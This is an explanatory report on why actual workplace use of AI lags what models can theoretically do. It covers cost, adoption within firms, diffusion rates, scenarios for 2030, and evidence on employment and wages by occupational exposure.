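A rule that a licensed person must make a decision limits how much of the work people can hand over to a model, but the model can still help prepare the decision. A ban on showing the model the necessary information is a stronger barrier because the model can then neither make the decision nor help prepare it. Changing how the information is stored can solve a confidentiality problem without a change in the law, but it can't remove the licensing rule.

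### Cost

AI can be capable of a task and still cost more than a person, as robots show most clearly. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks but are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. The second figure also includes desk work, so the two aren't directly comparable, but the gap is so large that cost must be a major barrier for robots.

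A robot has to do enough work in one place to pay for itself. Suppose one costs $20,000 a year to own and run, and does work that a company would otherwise pay someone $25 an hour to do. If the company uses it for two hours on each of 250 working days, it saves $12,500 in wages and loses $7,500 overall. At eight hours a day, it saves $50,000 in wages and comes out $30,000 ahead. Many physical tasks fill only a small part of the day, and a robot built for one of them may be useless for the rest.

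Language models avoid most of this problem. Companies pay for them by subscription or by use, and the same model can correct code and draft letters. Even a task that comes up for ten minutes a week can be worth giving to a model, because nobody has to buy and install a machine for it. Agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, can cost more, but for short desk tasks the model's fee is usually small compared with wages.

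Much of the cost of using language models is therefore people's time. Fin recommends judging a code change by its full cost, including salaries, management, review and rework, instead of by spending on the model. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour spends half an hour reviewing a change, the review costs $30. Halving the review time saves $15, while halving a $2 model fee saves $1.

### Top-down and bottom-up adoption

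How a company introduces AI also affects how much its employees use it. *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, November 2026) is based on 66 interviews at 58 US companies, including law firms, manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. All were Claude customers, and the researchers chose them for variety, not to represent the economy. The sample has no companies that ban AI or have found no use for it, so it may leave out the strongest barriers. The interviews can show how a barrier works inside a company, but not how common it is.

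In top-down adoption, managers choose a process and have it automated. According to *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the study, these projects sometimes made employees fear for their jobs or worry about surveillance. Some met resistance from the experts whose knowledge they needed. Their resistance is a serious obstacle because experts seem to get the best results from AI. In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that users who knew more about the subject of their work succeeded more often.

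In bottom-up adoption, employees find uses for themselves, and many now build their own software. Of about 100 such programs that the researchers could classify, 80% automated manual work, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built a program to monitor filtration rates, according to *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* on the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). But someone has to maintain these programs. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard with AI but dropped the idea after working out what it would cost.

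Useful methods may also fail to spread because employees have little reason to share them. One executive found that staff would not say how much time AI was saving them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Huxiu reports that, of the uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while only 7% directly benefited employees. Workers who reveal that they can do a job in half the time may get more work, but if they keep quiet, their colleagues go on doing the task by hand.

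When one person saves time with AI, others can also lose time. At one company, heavy users of Claude sent the IT team long AI-generated instructions, in one case seven pages. Suppose an employee saves 20 minutes by having Claude write a message, and ten colleagues each need five extra minutes to work out what it means. The company has lost a net 30 minutes, although the employee would reasonably report that AI had helped.

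The most valuable uses often involved reorganizing work. Some companies gave one person responsibility for a whole process that several people had shared. Others moved staff to bottlenecks that AI had not made faster, such as code review and decisions about sales or strategy. Suppose programmers write 10 changes a week and reviewers can check 12. If AI lets the programmers write 30, the reviewers can still check only 12, so the number of changes put into use rises by 20% instead of tripling. To get the rest of the gain, the company must add reviewers or find a safe way to review less.

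Most companies have not reorganized to this extent. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* cites a Deloitte finding that 34% of enterprises use AI to deeply transform their core processes and products, while the rest have made efficiency gains without redesigning how they operate. If the interviewees are right about where the value lies, many companies are missing the largest gains. But the companies that reorganized may have been those with the most to gain, so others can't count on the same results.

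### Anthropic's own workforce

Anthropic shows what can still limit AI use when most other barriers are gone. Its employees have the newest models, agents that can read their messages and calendars, and colleagues who build the technology. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research departments the ratio was 19 to 1, according to the Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026). An employee can run several agents at once, so these ratios compare running time, not the amount or value of the work.

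People's attention is now the scarce resource at Anthropic. According to the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), agents spend about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for someone to respond. In a 100-minute session, that would be 20 minutes of work and 80 of waiting. A model twice as fast would cut the session only to 90 minutes, and an instant one only to 80, unless people responded sooner.

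An idle agent costs a company much less than an idle employee, so a long wait does not necessarily mean a large loss. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The amount of material agents produce is a better sign that attention is scarce. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents write.

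Employees have responded by spending more time managing agents, which rose from 10% to 22% of their interactive Claude sessions. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes this partly to the company's growth and its hiring in non-technical roles. But meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who do not manage people, which suggests that some of the time AI saves on coding now goes to coordination.

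Despite these limits, engineers now submit about five times as many code changes as they did in December 2025. The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that engineers added much more code after adopting them. Their colleagues later deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than code written by people. This doesn't show that checking is unnecessary, because engineers may have caught the worst mistakes before accepting the code. The engineers also chose when to adopt agents, and those with the most suitable work may have started first.

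Other companies can't assume they will get the same results by buying the same tools. According to PYMNTS, Anthropic acknowledged that the findings of an earlier study of its engineers did not directly apply to other organizations. One employee in the newer study described "eternal pressure" to use Claude for everything, which few workers elsewhere are likely to face. If a clinic's software can't connect to Claude, that is a more basic problem than having too few people to read Claude's output.

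### What would remove each barrier

Better models would do little to remove some of these barriers. The table sorts them by the change that would help most, although some require more than one change.

| Change | Barriers it could remove | What it could mean for drug refills |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Frequent errors and some of the checking they require | Claude more reliably notices a conflict between two drugs |
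| Better software | No access to records, worries about stored data, programs that are hard to maintain | Claude works inside the clinic's record system |
| Changed rules | Bans on sharing information and requirements for human approval | Routine renewals no longer need individual approval |
| Reorganized firms | Bottlenecks in review and little reward for sharing methods | One trained person handles the difficult cases for several clinics |
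| Practice | Poor instructions, unnecessary checking and misplaced trust | Staff learn which requests Claude handles well |

People check Claude's work for different reasons, so different changes could reduce the checking. A nurse who doubts Claude's accuracy may check less as the model improves. If the law requires a clinician to approve every refill, that step would remain even if the model were perfect.

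Researchers could estimate the effect of a single barrier by finding places where only that barrier changed. For example, if one state allowed software to renew routine prescriptions without individual approval, researchers could compare its clinics with clinics in other states that use the same record system and model. If AI use rose by 30 percentage points in that state and by 10 elsewhere, the rule change would account for roughly 20 points, provided nothing else had changed differently between the states.

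## How fast use is catching up

Some of the barriers to using AI are probably falling, but the March study cannot show how quickly because Massenkoff and McCrory measured coverage only once. Coverage of computer and mathematics work, which they measured at 33%, could reach 80% within three years or soon level off at 40%.

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Use grows slowly while few people have tried the technology, fastest around the middle, and slowly again near a ceiling. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, coverage *u* grows each year by

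*k* × *u* × (1 − *u*/*C*)

where *C* is the ceiling and *k* is a growth parameter that sets the pace. The time needed to get from *u*₁ to *u*₂ is

(1/*k*) × ln[*u*₂(*C* − *u*₁) / (*u*₁(*C* − *u*₂))]

If the ceiling stays at 94%, coverage would take about 7.9 years to rise from 33% to 80% if *k* is 0.3 a year, and 2.4 years if it is 1.0. These figures are only illustrative because nobody has measured *k* for computer work. After one year, coverage would be about 40% at the slower rate and 56% at the faster one, so a second measurement with the same method would reveal a lot about the pace.

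Theoretical coverage also changes as models improve, and the 94% estimate may be too high. Actual use may level off well below what is feasible, because people prefer to do some work themselves or don't find AI worth the trouble. Current coverage of 33% is consistent with use levelling off at either 50% or 94%.

### What the Claude data show over time

Anthropic does not appear to have recalculated observed exposure since March. The June edition of its Economic Index compared users' estimates with the existing scores, and in September its economists still used those scores as the starting point for a model of the US economy. In mid-November, Anthropic still listed the Index as last updated on June 26.

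Other measures in the Index do cover several dates. One is the share of jobs in which people have used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, which was about 36% in the first edition, in February 2025, and 49% in the January 2026 edition. In the March edition, which uses data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that the figure had barely changed.

The 49% is cumulative, so a task that has appeared in any edition stays in the count. Some of the rise from 36% therefore comes from combining more samples. Because the figure cannot fall, a very small increase is close to the weakest result it can show. Almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. People may have stopped finding new kinds of work for Claude, or a million chats may be too few to include the rare ones. Observed exposure could still have risen in those three months, because a task can enter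 the cumulative count long before it reaches the March study's minimum.

Automated use has also risen unevenly. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that the automated share of chats rose from 41% in January 2025 to 49% in August, then fell to 45% in November. Most of the change came from chats in which people hand over a task with little discussion, which rose from 27% to 39% of chats and then fell to 32%. Anthropic still saw an upward trend, though a slower one than the August figure suggested. By February, however, the collaborative share had risen slightly further.

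Automated use through the API fell sharply by February 2026. That drop cannot lower observed exposure, which counts every API record as automated.

Experience with Claude might slow the rise in measured coverage. Anthropic found that people who signed up at least six months earlier go back and forth with Claude more than newer users do, and this collaborative use counts only half as much as automation. In 2025 it had suggested that experienced users would automate more. The experienced users' chats were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, or about 3 points when comparing chats on the same task. These users may have learned to use Claude better, but those who got little out of it may also have left, and Anthropic has no data on people who stopped using it.

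### Changes that break the series

A new observed exposure figure could differ from 33% even if everyone worked as before, because the products, the users and the sampling have all changed.

Coding is moving from the chat application to the API, where Claude Code now makes up a large share of the traffic. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematics tasks fell by 18% in chats and rose by 14% in the API. Under the March formula, moving a typical task entirely from chat to the API raises its score from about 0.73 to 1. Anthropic expects this move may signal more imminent change in the affected jobs, which is plausible, since an agent working on a programmer's files can take over more than a chatbot. But the score would rise by the same amount even if the programmer got no more help than before.

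Claude Code also splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task. An afternoon's work on one program might be recorded under testing, documentation and database design. More tasks could then reach the minimum without people giving Claude any more work.

The mix of users changes with the season and with Anthropic's growth. Between November and February, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of chats, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, while personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Work stayed at about 46%. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% of chats to 19%. Much of that drop came from the smaller share of coursework, the larger share of personal questions and coding moving to the API, rather than from AI spreading to new kinds of work.

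Earlier editions each used conversations from a single week. With the June edition, Anthropic began sampling some conversations every day and combining ordinary chats with those in Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. The choice of week can matter a great deal. Requests about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Several of an accountant's tasks could therefore pass the minimum in a sample from the week of the deadline but fall below it in one from May.

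To extend the March series, Anthropic would have to apply the old rules to the new data, using the same number of records from the same products. It could publish the result beside any improved version, so that readers could see whether a change came from the work itself or from the new method.

### The pace in surveys

Surveys that repeat much the same question give a better idea of speed. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18% in late 2025 to 25% at the start of November 2026. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, this implies a *k* of between 0.4 and 0.5 a year. Bick and colleagues found that the share of workers using generative AI rose from 41% in late 2025 to 45% in May 2026, which implies about 0.3, though four points is a small change to measure with a survey.

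At these rates, coverage of computer work would take roughly five to eight years to rise from 33% to 80%. Neither survey measures tasks, though, so coverage may grow at a different rate. It could grow faster than the number of firms using AI if existing users keep finding new uses, or more slowly if new users start with popular tasks such as writing and coding, which already count as covered.

### Earlier technologies

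People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet. Bick and colleagues found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The internet had reached about 20% two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and personal computers about 20% three years after IBM launched its first model.

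This comparison is about how quickly people try a technology, and chatbots are unusually easy to try. Early computer users had to buy a machine and early internet users needed a connection, but people can use a chatbot on devices they already own. The coverage gap depends instead on how quickly people and companies change their work to suit the technology.

Anthropic has also compared AI with earlier technologies by how use spreads geographically. The September 2025 *Anthropic Economic Index report* describes AI as starting in a few places and for a few tasks, as earlier technologies did, but spreading faster. The following January, Anthropic measured how quickly Claude use per person was evening out across US states. In its model, the gap between a state and the national average is multiplied by a constant factor every three months. A factor of 0.99 halves the gap in about 17 years, close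 to the pace at which important 20th-century technologies spread. The simplest estimate for Claude was 0.77, which halves the gap in eight months.

That estimate probably exaggerates the speed. A state whose use is high in one sample by chance tends to fall back in the next, which looks like convergence. Adjusting for this gave 0.89, which halves the gap in about 18 months. Anthropic concluded that states could reach equal use in two to five years, about ten times as fast as earlier technologies. With another three months of data, it revised this to five to nine years. Across countries, use became slightly more concentrated.

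The 20th-century benchmark comes from research on hiring, which found that jobs related to a new technology take around 50 years to spread fully across the country. Companies normally start hiring specialists in a place well after people there start using the technology, so some of the tenfold difference comes from comparing hiring with use. Equal use across states also wouldn't necessarily close the coverage gap. If people in every state used Claude for 10% of their work, the gap would still be large.

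### A backlog, slow diffusion or real limits

The same gap has led people to three different expectations, each of which implies something different about future data.

Massenkoff and McCrory forecast that actual coverage will grow to match theoretical coverage, and press reports suggested this would happen soon. In Fortune, Angelo described the lag as "just temporary" and cited a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, that AI would replace most professional work within a year to 18 months. The best argument for a quick catch-up is that AI products now include much of the software that raters had to imagine in 2023 when they judged which tasks AI could help with. Anthropic's own workforce also shows how fast use can grow once people have good tools and few restrictions. Wilmers and colleagues found gains beyond coding as agents spread through the company, which closed more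 sales per representative and processed more contracts.

If use is quickly catching up with what AI can theoretically do, actual coverage of computer work should rise by 15 to 20 percentage points a year. It should jump soon after the release of a better model or product, and much of the increase should come from tasks that once needed special software.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI methods can advance quickly while adoption takes decades, because people, companies and laws have to change first. One of their examples is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the large gains came about 40 years later, after they had redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them.

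Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, expects AI to improve very fast but to spread through the economy "more slowly" than most people assume, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). This is compatible with Massenkoff and McCrory's forecast, which has no deadline.

On this view, coverage should rise by a few percentage points a year even when models improve sharply. Increases should follow reorganization and rule changes more closely than new models, and companies doing the same work should differ widely in coverage for years.

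The gap could also mean that AI is less useful at work than the ratings suggest. Romero (2026), in *Anthropic's New AI Report Accidentally Reveals an Industry-Sized Weak Spot*, argues that the chart can just as well be read as showing AI's limits. He objects that Anthropic says the red area (actual use) will grow without explaining how. He wrongly attributes the blue area (theoretical coverage) to benchmarks and laboratory tests. It is based on ratings, which are weaker evidence than tests, so correcting his error strengthens his argument. A related explanation is that demand is weak, because people may find that a model does a task adequately but saves too little time to bother with.

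If limits or weak demand explain most of the gap, actual coverage should level off well below theoretical coverage. Removing a barrier, such as by connecting a chatbot to a clinic's records, should also make little difference to how much people use it.

Slow diffusion and real limits on AI would look alike for several years because both keep coverage low. The best way to tell them apart is to follow people who have tried AI for a task. If most keep using it and their colleagues gradually join in, diffusion is slow. If many go back to doing the task without it, AI is not good enough or not worth the effort. Claude's records are badly suited to this because they leave out people who stop using Claude, but a survey could ask workers which tasks they have stopped using AI for.

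The evidence so far fits gradual diffusion better than a backlog that will clear within a year or two. The surveys imply a *k* well below 1, few new kinds of tasks appeared in the February data, and Anthropic has lengthened its estimate for the states. The failures in the tests by Mertens and colleagues suggest that limits on what models can do also explain part of the gap, but that part is shrinking as models improve. Most of these data predate the models and agents of late 2026, so they could miss a recent acceleration.

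### Scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats capability and adoption as separate inputs to a model of the US economy. Capability is the share of all work made up of tasks AI affects, such as reviewing contracts. Adoption is how often people use AI for those tasks, for example in one contract review out of ten. Both follow logistic curves from mid-2026 to the start of 2030. The paper assigns no probabilities to its three scenarios.

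| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

A large gap between capability and use remains even in the substantial scenario of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, in which the economy grows at more than twice its normal rate. By 2030 in that scenario, AI can do about half of all knowledge work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. It is used in 40% of the work it can do, or about 19% of all knowledge work, so people still do most knowledge tasks without it.

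The model's formula implies a growth parameter, *k*, for each scenario. For the share of work that AI affects, *k* is about 0.14 a year in the modest scenario, 0.33 in the substantial one and 0.75 in the extreme one. At these rates, computer work in the illustration at the start of this section would go from 33% to 80% in about 17, 7 and 3 years, respectively. For how often people use AI for that work, *k* is about 0.23, 0.51 and 0.74. The recent pace in the Census survey, between 0.4 and 0.5, is closest to the substantial scenario, but the survey counts a firm as an AI user however little it uses AI.

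The model does not fully separate capability from adoption. Its 14% for mid-2026, which Korinek and colleagues call conservative, is the March study's observed exposure averaged over the whole economy. That figure measures how much AI is used, not what it can do today. The values for 2030 span the range of the 2023 feasibility ratings, which estimate capability. Some of the growth from 14% to 30% could therefore come from people starting to use AI for tasks that models can already do. This does not affect the GDP figures for given inputs, because the calculation uses only the product of the capability and adoption shares.

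Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the economy is on, though other economic shocks could obscure the early signs. GDP will be a poor guide at first because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. Observed exposure should differ between them sooner. The model's formula puts its economy-wide average in mid-2027 at about 16% in the modest scenario, 18% in the substantial one and 24% in the extreme one. Repeating the March measurement could identify the extreme scenario, but a change in sampling could easily hide the two-point difference between the other two.

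### What people expect

In a survey that Anthropic launched in April 2026, about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, now and in 12 months. Nearly six in ten chose a higher range for 12 months ahead than for the present, and Anthropic reports that over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People in highly exposed occupations expected about the same increase as everyone else.

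The respondents' estimates for today were higher than observed exposure and lower than theoretical exposure. This is weak evidence about the true size of the gap, because the respondents were frequent Claude users, about 30% of them in computer and mathematics occupations. They also judged what AI could do alone, which is a stricter test than whether it could halve the time a task takes. If their forecasts are right, capability will grow quickly, but they did not forecast how much of it people will use.

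In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues had the polling company Morning Consult survey 10,980 US adults. Of these, 24% said AI could already build and maintain a working software product as well as a skilled professional, 58% expected it to be able to by 2030, and 27% said it never would. The survey covered eight tasks, ranging from routine business emails to a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and the median respondent expected AI to handle six of them by 2030.

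The public nevertheless expects a large gap to remain in 2030. The median respondent predicted that people will use AI for 40% of the work it can do by then, the same share as in the substantial scenario. The middle half of the answers ranged from 22% to 61%, covering almost the whole range between the modest and extreme scenarios.

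## Whether low use explains the absence of visible job losses

Massenkoff and McCrory found a large coverage gap and no systematic rise in unemployment. These two findings do not by themselves show that jobs have held up because people use AI so little, or that losses will follow as the gap closes.

Economists can test whether low use explains the absence of visible job losses, because coverage already differs greatly between occupations. If it does, workers in heavily covered occupations should be doing worse than those in occupations with no coverage. Their losses should depend on how much people use AI, not just on what it could do, and should grow as use spreads.

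### Unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory looked for job losses in the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. Unemployed respondents report their previous job, so the economists could match them to observed exposure scores. They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% who have no observed exposure, and measured how the difference in their unemployment rates changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This comparison removes the effect of anything that raises unemployment equally in both groups.

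The difference widened slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero. The economists also found no rise when they varied the exposed group from the most exposed half of workers to the most exposed 5%. They found no clear effect among workers aged 22 to 25 or in unemployment insurance claims.

Anthropic's researchers estimate that their method would detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment rate. It would therefore detect a "Great Recession for white-collar workers," in which that rate doubled from 3% to 6%, but it could miss smaller losses. If firms cut 3% of the exposed group's jobs and a quarter of the workers who lost them were still looking for work at the time of the survey, the group's unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.75 points.

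The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to AI. Exposed workers earn 47% more on average and are almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. During the pandemic, unemployment rose much more among unexposed workers, who more often have to work in person. Another shock that hit one group harder could hide an effect of AI or be mistaken for one.

Unemployment has not risen even in the most heavily covered occupations, which counts against the simplest version of the argument that low use explains the absence of job losses. But an occupation can have high coverage even if its workers use AI for little of their work. Korinek and colleagues assume that people did 1.4% of all US work with AI in mid-2026. If the share of work done with AI is only a few percent even in heavily covered occupations, low use could still explain why unemployment has not risen.

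### Hiring of young workers

Unemployment figures can miss people who never get a first job, because they have no previous occupation to report and may stop looking. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore followed survey respondents aged 22 to 25 from month to month and counted how many started a new job. Throughout the period, about 2% a month started jobs in unexposed occupations. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024.

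The rate at which young people entered exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release. This drop is barely statistically significant, and there was no such fall for workers over 25. The young people who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a much larger sample, the payroll records of between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. It sorts occupations into five groups by theoretical exposure, using GPT-4's 2023 ratings. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with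 the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, which helps explain how young workers' employment could fall without a visible rise in unemployment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample.

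Some evidence links the decline in young workers' employment to AI use. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations using Claude usage records, employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation of additional automated use. Collaborative use showed no such link for young workers and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. Employment of the most exposed young workers also fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. These results fit the inference, but theoretical exposure predicts much the same decline, so the data do not clearly show whether actual use or theoretical exposure better explains it.

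AI may not be the cause at all. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the estimated gap between the most and least exposed occupations from 18 points to 9. This could mean that something else is hurting young graduates, or that AI is replacing the kind of knowledge they learned in college. Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, although they have since fallen well below their earlier position.

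The size of the gap is uncertain too. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed occupations fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources are similar, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference comes from education, health and public administration, where changes in the Census survey's weights may explain part of it.

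Job postings also suggest weaker hiring. A study by Klein Teeselink and Carey, described in *AI Exposure Scores*, found that postings fell 6.1% for occupations with high theoretical exposure. The drop seemed larger in countries with stricter employment protection, which suggests that AI's effect on hiring depends partly on labor law.

### Projected job growth and pay

Massenkoff and McCrory also compared their scores with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Each additional 10 points of observed exposure is associated with 0.6 points less projected growth. At that rate, an occupation with the programmers' score of 74.5% would be projected to grow about 4.5 points less than one with a score of zero. Theoretical exposure has no such link, which fits the idea that job losses follow actual use.

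This is weak support because the projections are forecasts, not job losses. Massenkoff and McCrory note that the bureau's past forecasts added little beyond simply extending existing trends. Yin and Ogut's correction for Claude's user base also weakened the link by nearly half.

Firms could also gain from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) combined the March study's Claude-based scores with government data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They estimate that real wages in occupations with observed exposure of at least 50% fell about 6.7% relative to other occupations after ChatGPT was released. They describe this as slower wage growth, but their regression measures wage levels.

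Edlich and Slok found no significant effect on employment and suggest that firms are compressing wages instead of cutting staff. But their employment estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth, so it cannot show that jobs have held up.

The wage result is also uncertain. The scores reflect only Claude's users, the paper covers fewer than half of US occupations, and pay may have changed for other reasons as the economy recovered from the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, though their data exclude bonuses. If the wage effect is real, workers would already be losing income while coverage is low, and waiting for job losses as the first sign of harm would miss this.

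### Why coverage need not translate evenly into jobs

Explaining the absence of visible job losses by low use assumes that jobs disappear roughly in step with the tasks AI takes over. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) shows why this may be wrong. In its model, a job's output is the product of the quality of all its tasks, so doing one task badly spoils the whole.

Suppose a worker has *h* hours for *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. With time split evenly, output is (*ah*/*n*)ⁿ. If a machine does *k* of the tasks at quality *θ*, the worker can divide the same hours among the rest, and output becomes

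*θ*ᵏ × (*ah*/(*n* − *k*))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For example, suppose a worker spends 10 hours a week on each of four tasks and does each at quality 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is 1. If a machine takes over two tasks at quality 1, the worker can spend 20 hours on each of the other two and do them at quality 2. Output rises to 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. If the machine does its tasks at only quality 0.5, output stays at 1.

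With two of the four tasks automated, the worker is as valuable as before or more so. If AI later becomes good enough to do all four, the firm no longer needs the worker. Employment could therefore hold steady while coverage rises, then drop suddenly when AI takes over the last task. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay by Alex Imas and a co-author, adds that firms have the most reason to automate the last task, because only then can they save the whole wage. Jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, may therefore be at greater risk than their low exposure to language models suggests.

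The model probably exaggerates how much workers gain from extra time. A lawyer with twice as long to prepare for a meeting seldom gives advice twice as good. The order of tasks also matters, because firms gain more when AI can do several consecutive steps in one run, according to *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026). Scattered coverage may therefore change little until AI can also do the steps in between.

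Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025) found a more gradual effect. They used résumés to identify what firms used AI for between 2010 and 2023, and matched these uses to the tasks of each occupation. They used differences in how many AI graduates came from the universities where each firm usually recruits to separate the effect of AI from the effects of other characteristics of the firms that adopt it.

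A one-standard-deviation increase in an occupation's average exposure reduced its share of the firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years. An equal increase in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5%. For instance, a customer service chatbot affects most of a representative's tasks, whereas software that files expense reports frees people to do the rest of their job. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset much of the remaining loss.

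The data largely predate generative AI, but the result somewhat supports the inference. Coverage is now concentrated in relatively few tasks, so workers still have other tasks to do. That protection should weaken as the gap closes and AI spreads to more of each job.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) emphasize how much skill is required by the tasks that remain after automation. Computers took over routine work from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results. Accounting clerks were left mostly with problems that require training. Between 1980 and 2018, their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their real hourly pay rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks were left mostly with simpler work, such as counting and stocking, which more people could do. Their number rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from about $14 to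 $12.

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the number of people qualified for the remaining work, though they concede that demand for accounting clerks may simply have stopped growing.

### Two jobs with equal coverage

Depending on demand, the same time savings from AI can have opposite effects on employment. Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims processors and a furniture company employs 100 kitchen designers. In both jobs, workers hand AI the tasks that take up 60% of their time, so observed exposure is 60%. AI halves the time those tasks take, so each claim or design takes 70% as long as before.

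Cheaper processing does not cause more accidents, so the insurer has the same number of claims and needs only 70 processors. The furniture company lowers its prices and attracts 50% more customers, so it needs 105 designers. If it attracted only 20% more, it would need 84. The designers keep all their jobs only if the company attracts at least 43% more customers.

The remaining tasks then affect pay. If AI takes over copying details from claim forms, the remaining processors mostly judge difficult cases, and their pay may rise. If AI judges those cases instead and the processors phone customers for missing documents, the insurer can hire people with less training and pay them less.

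Gans points out in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that firms may also redraw jobs around the tasks that remain. The insurer might give all the difficult cases to a few specialists and combine the phone work with another job. A measure that treats occupations as fixed would miss part of this change.

### Where the inference holds

Low use is most convincing as an explanation for young people entering occupations where AI use is mostly automated. Their employment has fallen behind, and the shortfall has grown as more people have used AI. If AI is the cause, low use may be limiting the damage, but it has not prevented it.

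The evidence on experienced workers does not fit the idea that job losses rise steadily with AI use. Their employment in exposed occupations has not fallen behind, even though 45% of US workers were using generative AI by May 2026. Their jobs could still be at risk if losses come only when AI covers the last few tasks, but there would be little sign of that risk in today's employment figures.

Comparing firms would be a better test than comparing occupations. If low use is protecting jobs, firms that hand many more tasks to AI should cut staff relative to firms with the same mix of occupations and similar sales growth. Firms that already intend to cut staff may adopt AI for that purpose, so researchers would need differences in AI use caused by something unrelated to hiring plans, such as the recruitment links that Hampole and colleagues used.
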